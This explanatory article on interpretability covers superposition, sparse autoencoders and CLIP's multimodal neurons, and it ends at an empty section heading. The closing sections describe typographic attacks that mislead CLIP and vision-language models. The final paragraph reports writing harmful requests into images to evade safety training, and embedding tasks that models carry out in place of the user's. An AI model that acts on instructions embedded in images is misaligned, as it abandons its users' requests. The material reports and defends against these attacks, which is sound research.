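# Abstract concept features in neural networks, from CLIP's multimodal neurons to multilingual language models

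## What is an abstract feature, and why did early interpretability researchers look for one?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure tunes on examples. Interpretability is the study of what such a network computes between input and output. An abstract feature is a property that the network represents in much the same way whatever form it takes in the input. For example, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported units in the image model CLIP that respond to the same concept in a photograph, a drawing or a written word. Later work found units in language models that respond to the same idea in several languages.

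Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that for decades the conventional wisdom held that neural networks were black boxes and that nobody could find out how they worked. Researchers looked for abstract features because a network would be much easier to understand if its parts represented things people already have words for.

### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds the results, and outputs a single number, called its activation for that input. Many networks replace negative sums with zero, a rule called ReLU. Image models take pixels as input, while language models take tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model computes a set of activations for each token at every layer.

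A layer's activations, listed in order, are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. In an invented layer with two neurons, text about snow gives the activations (4, 3), football (4, 0) and banking (0, 3). Neither neuron alone distinguishes snow, because the first is just as active for football and the second for banking. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction (0.8, 0.6) and adding the results measures how far a point lies along that direction. Snow scores 5, football 3.2 and banking 1.8, so a threshold of 4 separates snow from the other two.

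A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of neuron activations. A single neuron is a special case, such as the direction (1, 0) or (0, 1) in a layer of two neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a famous example from networks that turn words into vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The idea that features are directions is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence, including several counterexamples, and treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

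Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for a direction inside the network and for the thing outside it that the direction stands for, such as snow. Separating the two senses lets us ask what makes a direction stand for cats rather than for cat-shaped things.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

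Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned the hope of readable networks into a research programme. They had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons, and they took most of their examples from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They put forward three claims:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
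- Weights connect features into circuits, small subgraphs of the network that people can also study and understand.
- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" presents its claims as deliberately speculative and models them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

Their best-supported features were curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. When the researchers optimised an image to excite one of these neurons, curves appeared in it. When they rotated a picture that excited one detector, that detector stopped responding and the one for a neighbouring angle became active. They worked out from the weights how the network detected curves, and when they set weights by hand to follow the same method, they got much the same behaviour.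 They also found that later neurons that detect circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors. This is a different kind of evidence, because it concerns how the network uses the feature as well as what activates it.

One of their circuits shows how a network can build a response that doesn't depend on form. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways, each of which suppresses the other. A later neuron responds to either orientation. The network could have used a cruder method, such as detecting eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

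Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal, since they had seen only curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image networks. Barez and colleagues now distinguish a weak version of universality, in which networks arrive at similar methods, from a strong version, in which their internal representations also converge. They find the strong version less well supported.

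The hope rested mostly on the belief, stated in the essay, that "neural networks consist of meaningful, understandable features." A year later Gabriel Goh, who led the work on CLIP's neurons, told Fortune (2021) that networks might be "not as incomprehensible as we might think". "Understandable" could mean that people can grasp a feature once somebody has explained it, or that they already had the concept. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. These neurons confused the researchers at first but made sense later, which supports the first meaning and, if anything, counts against the second. Elhage and colleagues later declined to define features as concepts that humans understand, because a program like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might discover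 a chemical structure that no chemist recognises.

### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons do not even meet the weaker standard. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether some subtle property shared by cars and cats explained this. They concluded that none did, and that the neuron was detecting whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately.

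The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons because features share neurons. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer, and in the next layer it spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. This causes few errors as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were common, the network represented the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons formed even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

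Polysemanticity makes abstract features especially hard to identify, because abstract and polysemantic neurons can both respond to inputs that look nothing alike. A neuron that responds to a photograph of a dog and to the written word "dog" differs from one that responds to cats and cars because its inputs share a meaning. Somebody has to judge whether they do, since the activations alone don't show it.

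### How CLIP learns from captions

InceptionV1 was trained only to assign photographs to categories, which did little to connect a picture of a dog with the word "dog". CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), was trained on 400 million images collected from the internet together with the text that accompanied them. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image–caption pairs and measures, for every combination of an image and a caption, how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Only 32,768 of these roughly 1.07 billion combinations are real pairs. The step then adjusts both networks so that the real pairs score higher and the false ones lower.

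OpenAI first tried to make a model predict the words of each caption. Matching whole captions to images turned out to be far more efficient, and it probably also favours abstraction. A photograph of a man in a Spider-Man costume, a comic-book drawing of the character and a poster with his name on it are all likely to have captions that mention Spider-Man, so the image network does better if it gives all three similar outputs. OpenAI reported that CLIP contains a neuron that responds to all three. The neuron is in the image network, so it responds to the written name as a picture.

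### Sparse autoencoders

In language models single neurons are a much worse place to start. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. If features are directions that many neurons share, the thing to do is to look for the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used it to extract millions of features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In slightly simplified notation, their autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector like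 this:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

- $x$ is the list of activations at one place in the model, for one token, and $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.
- $F$ is the number of units in the autoencoder, up to 34 million in this case.
- $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to unit $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that unit is on $x$.
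- $e_i$ is a list of weights that detects when unit $i$ should be active, and $c_i$ is an offset that sets how much evidence it needs.
- $b$ is a fixed starting point, the same for every input.

Training adjusts $b$ and every $d_i$, $e_i$ and $c_i$ to make the following loss small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert \,\Big]$$

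Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over many activations, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The term $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ is the reconstruction error. The remaining term penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalizing the number of active units instead would give the training procedure no gradient to follow, as Barez and colleagues explain. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate.

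Suppose an autoencoder for the two-neuron layer has three units, with directions (0.8, 0.6) for snow, (1, 0) for football and (0, 1) for banking, and $b$ is zero. It can rebuild the snow activations (4, 3) exactly by setting the snow unit to 5, with a sparsity penalty of 5λ, or by setting football to 4 and banking to 3, with a penalty of 7λ. The loss is therefore lower when it uses the snow unit. With detection weights of 5/4 and 5/3 and an offset of −5, the snow unit takes the value 5 on snow text and 0 on football or banking text, so the two neurons can represent three features. However, a text about a football club's finances, with activations (4, 3), would also register as snow.

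Researchers also call the units of a sparse autoencoder features. Calling them dictionary features makes clear that they belong to the autoencoder and not to the model. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. A sparse autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations well from few units. Neither its formula nor its loss includes a term for meaning or for the model's output, so researchers need separate experiments to test whether a dictionary feature corresponds to a concept and whether the model uses it.

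### Invariance, use and match

Saying that a network "has a feature for snow" can involve up to three claims about a unit in the network. Invariance means that the unit responds the same way to the same meaning in different forms. Researchers test it by presenting the same content as a picture, as a word, or in several languages. Use means that the model computes with the unit. Researchers test this by intervening, for instance by steering, which means setting the unit to a chosen value while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Match means that the unit responds to exactly the cases that a human concept covers. Researchers need to test this with near misses as well as good examples.

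Several papers make similar distinctions. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, says that part of a model represents a concept if the part is active on instances of the concept and if removing or changing the part alters the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, apply these two conditions to dictionary features. Templeton and colleagues test influence on behaviour separately from specificity, which is how often the named concept is present when the feature is active. Neither test measures sensitivity, which is how often the feature is active when the concept is present, but a feature must be both specific and sensitive to match a concept.

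A unit can be invariant without affecting the network's decisions. For example, a network might decide where a road authority sends its ploughs, using camera pictures and drivers' messages in English and Finnish. One unit is active for pictures of snowy roads, for the message "snow on the road" and for the same message in Finnish, so it is invariant to the form of the input. If an engineer fixes the unit at zero, the same ploughs still go to the same roads, because the decision depends on other units that track temperature and stopped traffic.

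Now suppose that in a second network the same intervention keeps the ploughs in the depot, so the network does use the unit. The engineer tests harder cases and finds that the unit is also active for drifting sand and for gravel from a spilled load, in pictures and in both languages, but never for snow on a mountainside. Of 100 inputs that activate it, 70 contain snow, a specificity of 70%. Of 140 inputs that contain snow, it is active on those same 70, a sensitivity of 50%. The unit is invariant and the network relies on it, but it responds to something like "loose material lying on a road", so anyone who trusted the label "snow" would wrongly expect it to be inactive in a sandstorm.

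How much this damages the hope behind *Zoom In* depends on what counts as a human concept. Freiesleben requires only that at least one person uses the concept and can communicate about it. "Loose material lying on a road" would count once someone at the depot started talking about it that way. So it is fairly easy to show that a feature doesn't fit the label a researcher gave it, but much harder to show that it fits no concept people have or could learn. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, but doubts that single units represent either kind.

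## What did the 2021 study of CLIP find?

Goh and colleagues framed their article on CLIP around a comparison with the human brain. In 2005 neuroscientists had reported brain cells that respond to a particular person in photographs, in drawings and sometimes in writing, and CLIP seemed to contain something similar. The neuroscientists were more cautious than much of the press in interpreting the brain cells.

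### Concept cells in the human brain

For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded brain activity in eight people with epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the patients' seizures began, which let the researchers record from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that helps form long-term memories. In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, animals, objects and buildings. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different versions of each picture that had set off a response, mixed in with other pictures.

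The electrodes picked up 993 units, each either a single cell or a few neighbouring cells whose signals the team could not separate. Of these, 132 responded strongly to at least one picture, and 51 of the 132 (38.6%) were invariant, meaning that they responded mainly to different pictures of the same person, animal, building or object. To test for this, the team calculated how likely a picture of, say, Jennifer Aniston was to produce a stronger response than a picture of something else. A unit with no preference scores 0.5, and a unit counted as invariant only if its score was higher than the scores from 99 random groupings of the same pictures. The best-known cell scored 1.00, responding to all seven photographs of Aniston by herself and to none of the other 80 pictures.

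Responses to written names were much rarer. Only eight of the 132 units responded to both a person or thing and its name, while ignoring other names. One responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some in her Catwoman costume, to a drawing of her, and to her written name. It did not respond to pictures of somebody else as Catwoman. Another unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to its written name, and to the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House, so the unit's response matched what the patient thought the picture showed.

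Science writers soon connected these findings with the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds to one's grandmother and to nothing else. Quian Quiroga did not accept that interpretation, at least in its original sense, as Barwich recounts in *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019). The 2005 paper gives three reasons against it. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things. Each session lasted only about half an hour, so the team could test only a tiny fraction of what a patient knew. And if each cell responded to only one thing, a set of about 90 pictures would be very unlikely to include it, so the cells that did respond probably responded to other things too.

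Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated from 1,425 units in 11 patients that a typical cell responds to about 0.54% of the things a person can recognise. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each cell responds to somewhere between 50 and 150 of them. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, so around 5 million of them would respond to any one thing. They regarded these figures as upper limits, partly because the patients had mostly seen familiar people and places.

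Not everybody agrees that this rules out grandmother cells. According to a commentary on Barwich's article, concept cells and grandmother cells are the same thing, since researchers define both as invariant and multimodal. The dispute is partly about words. A day after the first test, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. One could describe the cell as responding to two concepts or to one, roughly "the blonde women in *Friends*", and more recordings would not settle which description is right.

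### How Goh and colleagues examined CLIP

Goh and colleagues could pass millions of images through CLIP and record every neuron's activation for each one. They studied the last convolutional layer of the image network in four versions of CLIP, focusing on a mid-sized version, RN50x4, which has about 2,560 neurons in that layer.

The researchers started with three quick checks on each neuron. They collected the images from a large dataset that activated it most. They used feature visualisation, which optimises an image to activate the neuron and had earlier produced curves for InceptionV1's curve detectors. They also turned a dictionary of English words into pictures of text to see which words activated the neuron most. This last check allowed them to call a neuron multimodal.

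Feature visualisation works badly on a neuron that responds to faces, logos and words, because the optimised image tends to show all of them on top of each other or only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore developed a version that they could steer towards a chosen theme. For faces, they trained a small classifier on CLIP's lower layers to tell pictures of faces from ordinary pictures, then optimised for images that activated the neuron and that the classifier scored as faces. They did the same for text, logos, architecture, indoor scenes and nature. A person could then compare the face, the logo and the lettering generated for the same neuron.

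All of these methods focus on what excites a neuron most, and strong activations are rare. For a few neurons, the team also divided the range of activations into equal bands, from strong inhibition to strong excitation, and drew the same number of images from each band. A person then categorized the images without knowing how active the neuron had been on each. This estimates the neuron's specificity at every level of activation, but Goh and colleagues pointed out that it reveals little about sensitivity. Most images leave a neuron near zero, so even if the neuron misses many pictures of its supposed subject, they may be too small a share of the images near zero to show up much in the sample.

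The blind labelling mattered because a neuron's top images can be misleading. One neuron responds most strongly to the flags, country names and television networks of East Africa, so from its top images alone it would have looked like a neuron for East African countries. In the middle of its range, where far more images fall, it responds mostly to the ethnicity of the people in the picture.

### People, regions and moods

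Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76% of them to be interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic, with meanings that each made sense separately, and 6% made no sense to the researchers. Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The researchers also relied on their own judgement, with no fixed test for what counts as interpretable, so the result shows that people could usually find a description for a neuron, but not that the description was accurate.

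The Spider-Man neuron became the study's best-known example. It responds to the hero in his various forms, to drawings of his enemies and to the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with a person detector from InceptionV1, an older network, that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. The Spider-Man neuron is far more invariant than anything they had seen in InceptionV1. However, it also responds to photographs of actual spiders, which the concept of Spider-Man does not cover.

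The researchers examined one person neuron much more closely than the others. It responds to Donald Trump in photographs, caricatures and effigies, and to his slogans and campaign hats. They labelled about 650 images from across its range of activation, and more than 90% of those that activated it beyond 30 standard deviations were related to him. They also searched the web for pictures of various people giving a speech at a microphone. The neuron responded to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon too, though less than to Trump, and they thought its response matched their own sense of how closely each person was associated with him.

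The same neuron takes strongly negative values for rainbow flags and for photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. The labelling had included only four such images, so the team checked about twenty more from a web search, and the neuron's values were reliably negative for these too. Researchers can see this pattern in the values before the ReLU, but the ReLU removes negative values, so later parts of the network receive little or none of it.

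Around 4% of the neurons in the layer respond mainly to a particular part of the world, or up to 8% on a looser definition. They respond to the names of countries and cities, to local buildings, clothing, animals and politicians, and often to the matching part of an unlabelled world map. Some cover half the globe and others a stretch of coast. The team also found neurons for emotions, religions, art styles, holidays, brands, seasons, colours and small numbers of repeated objects. The neuron for yellow responds to the colour and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

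These neurons vary between versions of CLIP. Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every version. Every version had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom, and RN50x4 had three neurons for different parts of Africa where another version had one. How often a place appears in the training data does not fully explain these differences. Goh and colleagues' intuition was that a concept gets its own neuron less reliably when it belongs to a natural larger group. A neuron for Europe can also cover Britain, whereas Australia is both a country and a continent, so it has no such group. The variation suggests that the third claim of *Zoom In*, that similar features form in different networks, is too strong if "feature" means a single neuron. A version of CLIP without a British neuron may still represent Britain through several neurons together.

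### How the neurons combine

Most famous people have no neuron of their own either. CLIP represents them by combinations of neurons, often related ones. For example, it has no Jennifer Aniston neuron, but its *Friends* neuron responds to her. CLIP can also often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers found neither a San Francisco neuron nor a neat breakdown into ideas such as "California" and "city". They supposed that the activations still contained the information, as a direction or in some more complicated form.

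Goh and colleagues tested how much a few neurons can do together by training a simple classifier on top of CLIP's neurons. It sorted photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, using only about three neurons per category. The right answer was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of photographs, which is poor for an image classifier but far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing. The weights also formed a rough hierarchy. Neurons for birds counted towards bald eagles, magpies and storks, and neurons for string instruments counted towards violins and banjos. ImageNet takes its categories from a database that arranges them in a similar hierarchy, but CLIP never had access to that database. The result shows that single neurons carry a lot of information about these categories, but not what CLIP does with that information, since the researchers added the classifier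 themselves.

CLIP's own output is a score for how well an image and a text fit together. If one ignores where things are in the picture, the score is roughly

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{x^{\top} W\, t}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

- $x$ is the list of activations of the image neurons in the last layer.
- $t$ is the list of numbers that the text network produces for the text.
- $W$ is a fixed table of weights that connects the two.

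For a given text, $Wt$ contains one weight for every image neuron, which measures how much the neuron counts for or against the text. Goh and colleagues used sentences such as "I feel jealous" to find which image neurons count towards each emotion on a list that psychologists use. There are many more emotion words than emotion neurons, and CLIP seems to represent the remaining emotions by adding neurons together. Jealous is success plus grumpy, bored is relaxed plus grumpy, and surprised is celebration plus shock. When they reduced all the emotions to two dimensions, they roughly recovered the two that psychologists use most, how pleasant a mood is and how agitated it is.

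Some of these sums include questionable associations with groups of people. "Accepted" includes a neuron for LGBT symbols, "confident" includes one for overweight people, and "pressured" includes one for Asian culture. The researchers also manually removed neurons that respond to bigrams (pairs of letters or words), so the sums look simpler than what CLIP computes.

The researchers ran one experiment that bears on whether CLIP uses these neurons. For each of the sums they had published, they gave CLIP a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the most important neuron, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. CLIP's output therefore depends on these neurons. But the neurons are right next to the output, where activating a neuron with a positive weight is almost bound to raise the score, and the experiment was meant to check the approximation in the formula. It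 does not show that CLIP works out a mood in several steps and uses the neuron along the way.

### Concepts or topics

Neuroscientists use the term "concept neurons" for cells like the Halle Berry neuron. Goh and colleagues considered using the term for CLIP but decided against it because it "might encourage people to overinterpret these artificial neurons". They preferred to compare CLIP's neurons with the topic features of language models, which are active for any text on a subject. A topic neuron responds to things that tend to appear together. The Barack Obama neuron is weakly active for Michelle Obama, the morning neuron responds to breakfast, and the Hitler neuron responds slightly to German food.

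This comparison fits the evidence better than the more famous one with the brain, although brain cells are associative too. The Aniston cell, for example, also responded to Lisa Kudrow. The comparison also fits the way CLIP learns from captions, since that training doesn't reward a neuron for responding only to examples of a human concept. These neurons are strongly invariant, in the sense used in the previous section, and they match human topics much better than human concepts.

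Some of the associations are ugly, even in neurons that are easy to name. OpenAI reported a Middle East neuron that is also associated with terrorism, an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh and colleagues also compared CLIP's responses to pictures of different words. Apart from words containing "terror", "Muslims" produced the response most similar to that for "terrorist".

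Other neurons, which Goh and colleagues called conjoined, respond to unrelated things. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to actors and velociraptors. Unlike the cats and cars in InceptionV1, these things have one superficial similarity, which in these two cases seems to be spelling. The neurons also respond to pictures and words related to each meaning. The researchers thought that such neurons might be left over from early in training, when CLIP could not yet tell the words apart, but they could not rule out coincidence.

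Spelling and meaning also mix when CLIP processes pictures of words. The nearest neighbours of "France" include "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". Those of "Xbox" include "Nintendo" and "Lightbox". A few neurons in the layer respond only to letters, such as one for words ending in "-ing". Goh and colleagues suspected that these neurons help CLIP represent text it cannot fully read.

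CLIP's ability to read is also limited to the Latin alphabet. Although OpenAI had filtered the training data for English, one neuron for positive sentiments responds to "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and to the Indonesian "Selamat". The researchers found no case in which CLIP connected a written word in Arabic, Chinese or Japanese with its meaning. It recognises the script and activates the neuron for the region. On this evidence, a picture of the Chinese word for "spider" would activate a neuron for China but not the Spider-Man neuron. The researchers could not tell whether the difference arose because more French and German got through the filter or because a new language is easier to learn in a familiar alphabet.

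### The apple labelled "iPod"

If a neuron responds to a written word as it does to the thing the word names, writing that word on a different object should make the network misclassify it. Goh and colleagues tested this by putting handwritten labels on household objects. They called this a typographic attack and noted that a six-year-old could carry it out. When they taped a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, CLIP was more confident in this answer than it had been in the correct one.

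To measure how often it works, they pasted a short text in eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one example CLIP gave a picture of a chihuahua a probability of 17.5% of being a chihuahua, ahead of several other small dogs. With "pizza" written across it, the probability of pizza was 83.7%. An attack counted as a success if the target category became the most likely one and had not been so before. Without any attack, CLIP classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. Against classifiers trained on CLIP's neurons, four of the attacks did as follows:

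| Pasted text | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The article's text gives a success rate of 97% for the best attacks, slightly higher than any figure in this table. The difference is too small to matter, and it may come from the other kind of classifier tested, in which CLIP compares the image directly with the names of the categories.

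Three of the four texts do not name their target, such as "meow" for cats and dollar signs for piggy banks. The researchers found these two attacks, and "trash", by looking through the neurons for ones sensitive to particular texts. OpenAI described the piggy bank attack as forcing a finance neuron to activate, since that neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. The attack is suggestive, but it is not a clean test of the neuron. Pasting text on a picture changes many neurons at once, and nobody held the finance neuron at its old value to see whether the attack would still succeed.

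The attacks raise the question of whether these responses show abstraction or confusion. CLIP classifies an apple with "iPod" taped to it as an iPod because of the same kind of response that made the Spider-Man neuron look impressive. An invariant "iPod" neuron should respond to the written word as well as the device. The response also suits CLIP's training, since the caption of such a photograph would very probably mention an iPod, and it is an error only when the task is to identify the object.

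A person can answer either question easily because she can tell the apple from its label. The brain seems to use different cells for identity and for sensory detail. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues recorded responses to pictures, written names and spoken names. They argue that cells in the medial temporal lobe mostly carry no information about the form in which a person appears, and that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, supplies the sensory detail. Conflicting words do still interfere with people's answers. People take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word "green" is printed in red, which psychologists call the Stroop effect. CLIP cannot take extra time over a difficult input, and it made many errors when Goh and colleagues gave it such words.

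A neuron can respond to both a thing and its written name without the network losing the difference between them, provided that something else in the network records whether the thing was there or only its name. If CLIP had lost that information, no later processing could recover it. Several teams have since looked for this information in CLIP.

### Separating reading from seeing

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, first measured how similarly CLIP's image network represents a written word and the thing it names. They had the network match each photograph with a picture of the right word, such as a photograph of a playground with a picture of the word "playground". It chose correctly for 15.6% of photographs in a collection of 365 kinds of place and for 10.6% in ImageNet. Guessing would score well under 1%. When CLIP instead compared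 the same ImageNet photographs with category names processed by the text network, it scored 56.7%, even without carefully worded prompts. The image network does link words with the things they name, but much less closely than one might expect from a few striking neurons.

They also tested CLIP on nonsense strings of random letters. Given a picture of such a string, CLIP picked the right string from 20,000 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real English words. CLIP had almost certainly never seen these strings, and they have no meaning, so some of its reading must rely on the letters alone.

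If reading is partly a separate ability, it might occupy its own part of the 512 numbers that CLIP produces for an image. Materzyńska and colleagues trained two projections, which are fixed ways of turning the 512 numbers into a shorter list. One was trained to keep the written text and discard the scene, and it worked best with 64 numbers. The other was trained to keep the scene and discard the text. They then took 180 photographs of 20 objects with misleading labels. CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of the photographs without a projection, and in 77.2% with the text-discarding projection. That projection was trained on computer-generated lettering but also worked on real labels.

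The same kind of projection lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 56.7% to 50.4%. On photographs with text pasted over them, it raised accuracy from 33.0% to only 40.6%, well below what CLIP achieves without the text. CLIP's output preserves much of the distinction between what is pictured and what is written, in a form that a simple calculation can use, but the two are not fully separate.

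In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced where in the network CLIP picks up words written in an image. They studied versions of CLIP whose image network is a transformer, unlike the convolutional network that Goh and colleagues described. The transformer cuts the image into patches and adds one extra position, the class token, which becomes the output. Small components called attention heads gather information from the patches into the class token, and each head controls how much comes from each patch. At every layer, the team tried to identify both the object in the picture and the word pasted over it from the class token. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, and by the last layer a simple classifier could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

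A few heads in that second half pay unusual attention to patches with text. The head with the highest score in the smallest model also reacted to watermarks and copyright notices already in the original photographs. To test whether such heads cause the errors, Hufe and colleagues changed how much these heads took from the patches, a kind of intervention that was never done on the finance neuron. Increasing the amount made the attacks work better, and reducing it made CLIP name the object more often.

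They then built a defence by switching off such heads one after another, keeping each change that helped and stopping before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by more than a percentage point. They switched off at most about a tenth of the heads. In the smallest model, accuracy on photographs with misleading text rose from 47% to 67%, compared with 75% on the untouched photographs. The method also worked on a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions, where written labels had lowered accuracy by up to 22 points and switching off the heads recovered up to 19.

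Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, chose the heads differently. They trained a transcoder that gives each head its own set of dictionary features, and collected the images that activate each feature. For some heads these images resemble each other, such as ducks or film cameras, while for others they share only some lettering. They call these semantic and lexical heads, and leave many heads in between unclassified. They identified lexical heads in two ways, by how little a feature's images resemble each other ("clarity") and by how much the features depend on patches with text ("attribution"). Then they made those heads ignore the patches with text. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five sizes of CLIP, first on ordinary photographs and then on three collections of objects with misleading text.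 Defense-Prefix, an earlier method by Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui, puts a learned token in front of each category name and does not change the image network.

| Defence | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
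| Liu and colleagues, attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

Hufe and colleagues reported somewhat better figures for Dyslexify when they used more data, including 72.2% on PAINT, so the ranking of the newest methods is somewhat uncertain. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) used dictionary features instead, and Liu and colleagues reported that this performed about as well as Defense-Prefix. More importantly, removing a small part of the network takes away most of the labels' effect and leaves object recognition almost unchanged.

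"Confusion" is therefore too strong a word for what happens inside CLIP. At least in the transformer versions, information about written words reaches the output largely through separate attention heads, and the output still contains enough information to distinguish a word from an object. The error arises because the usual way of using CLIP compares the whole output with a category name, and counts evidence from a written label in the same way as evidence from an object. However, none of these studies examined the neurons in RN50x4. It is a reasonable guess that the Spider-Man neuron combines information about written words and objects after the network has processed them separately, but somebody would have to trace its inputs to find out. A later section discusses whether dictionary features of CLIP combine the two or keep them separate.

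### Do newer models make the same mistake?

CLIP only scores how well pictures and texts match. Newer vision-language models attach an image network, often CLIP's own, to a large language model that can answer questions about a picture. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) found that misleading text in a picture still lowered the accuracy of these models by up to 33%. The researchers got the most effective text by asking the models themselves what would be misleading.

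*SCAM* (2025) introduced a larger test with real objects. Each photograph shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and the model has to choose between the object and the word. The researchers also made a copy of each photograph without the note and another with the word added digitally. Accuracy fell significantly both for models like CLIP and for those with a language model attached, and digital words lowered it as much as handwritten ones. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies the same attack on household robots, cites an average accuracy drop of 26% across the 99 models *SCAM* tested. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

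The defences that work on CLIP may not work on other vision-language models. Hufe and colleagues stop the lexical heads from writing to the class token, but many of these models also use the patches directly, and the patches still contain the text. People want these models to read signs and documents, so for some purposes the image network cannot discard the writing. The language model then has to determine whether a word in the picture describes the object, is next to it by accident, or is there to deceive.

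Some attacks go further and use the writing as a command. *QuISE* (2026) lists work in which researchers wrote a harmful request into an image to get past safety training that would have caught it as text. In other work, researchers embedded a new task in the image, and the model did that instead of the user's task.

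## What did sparse autoencoders add in Claude 3 Sonnet?

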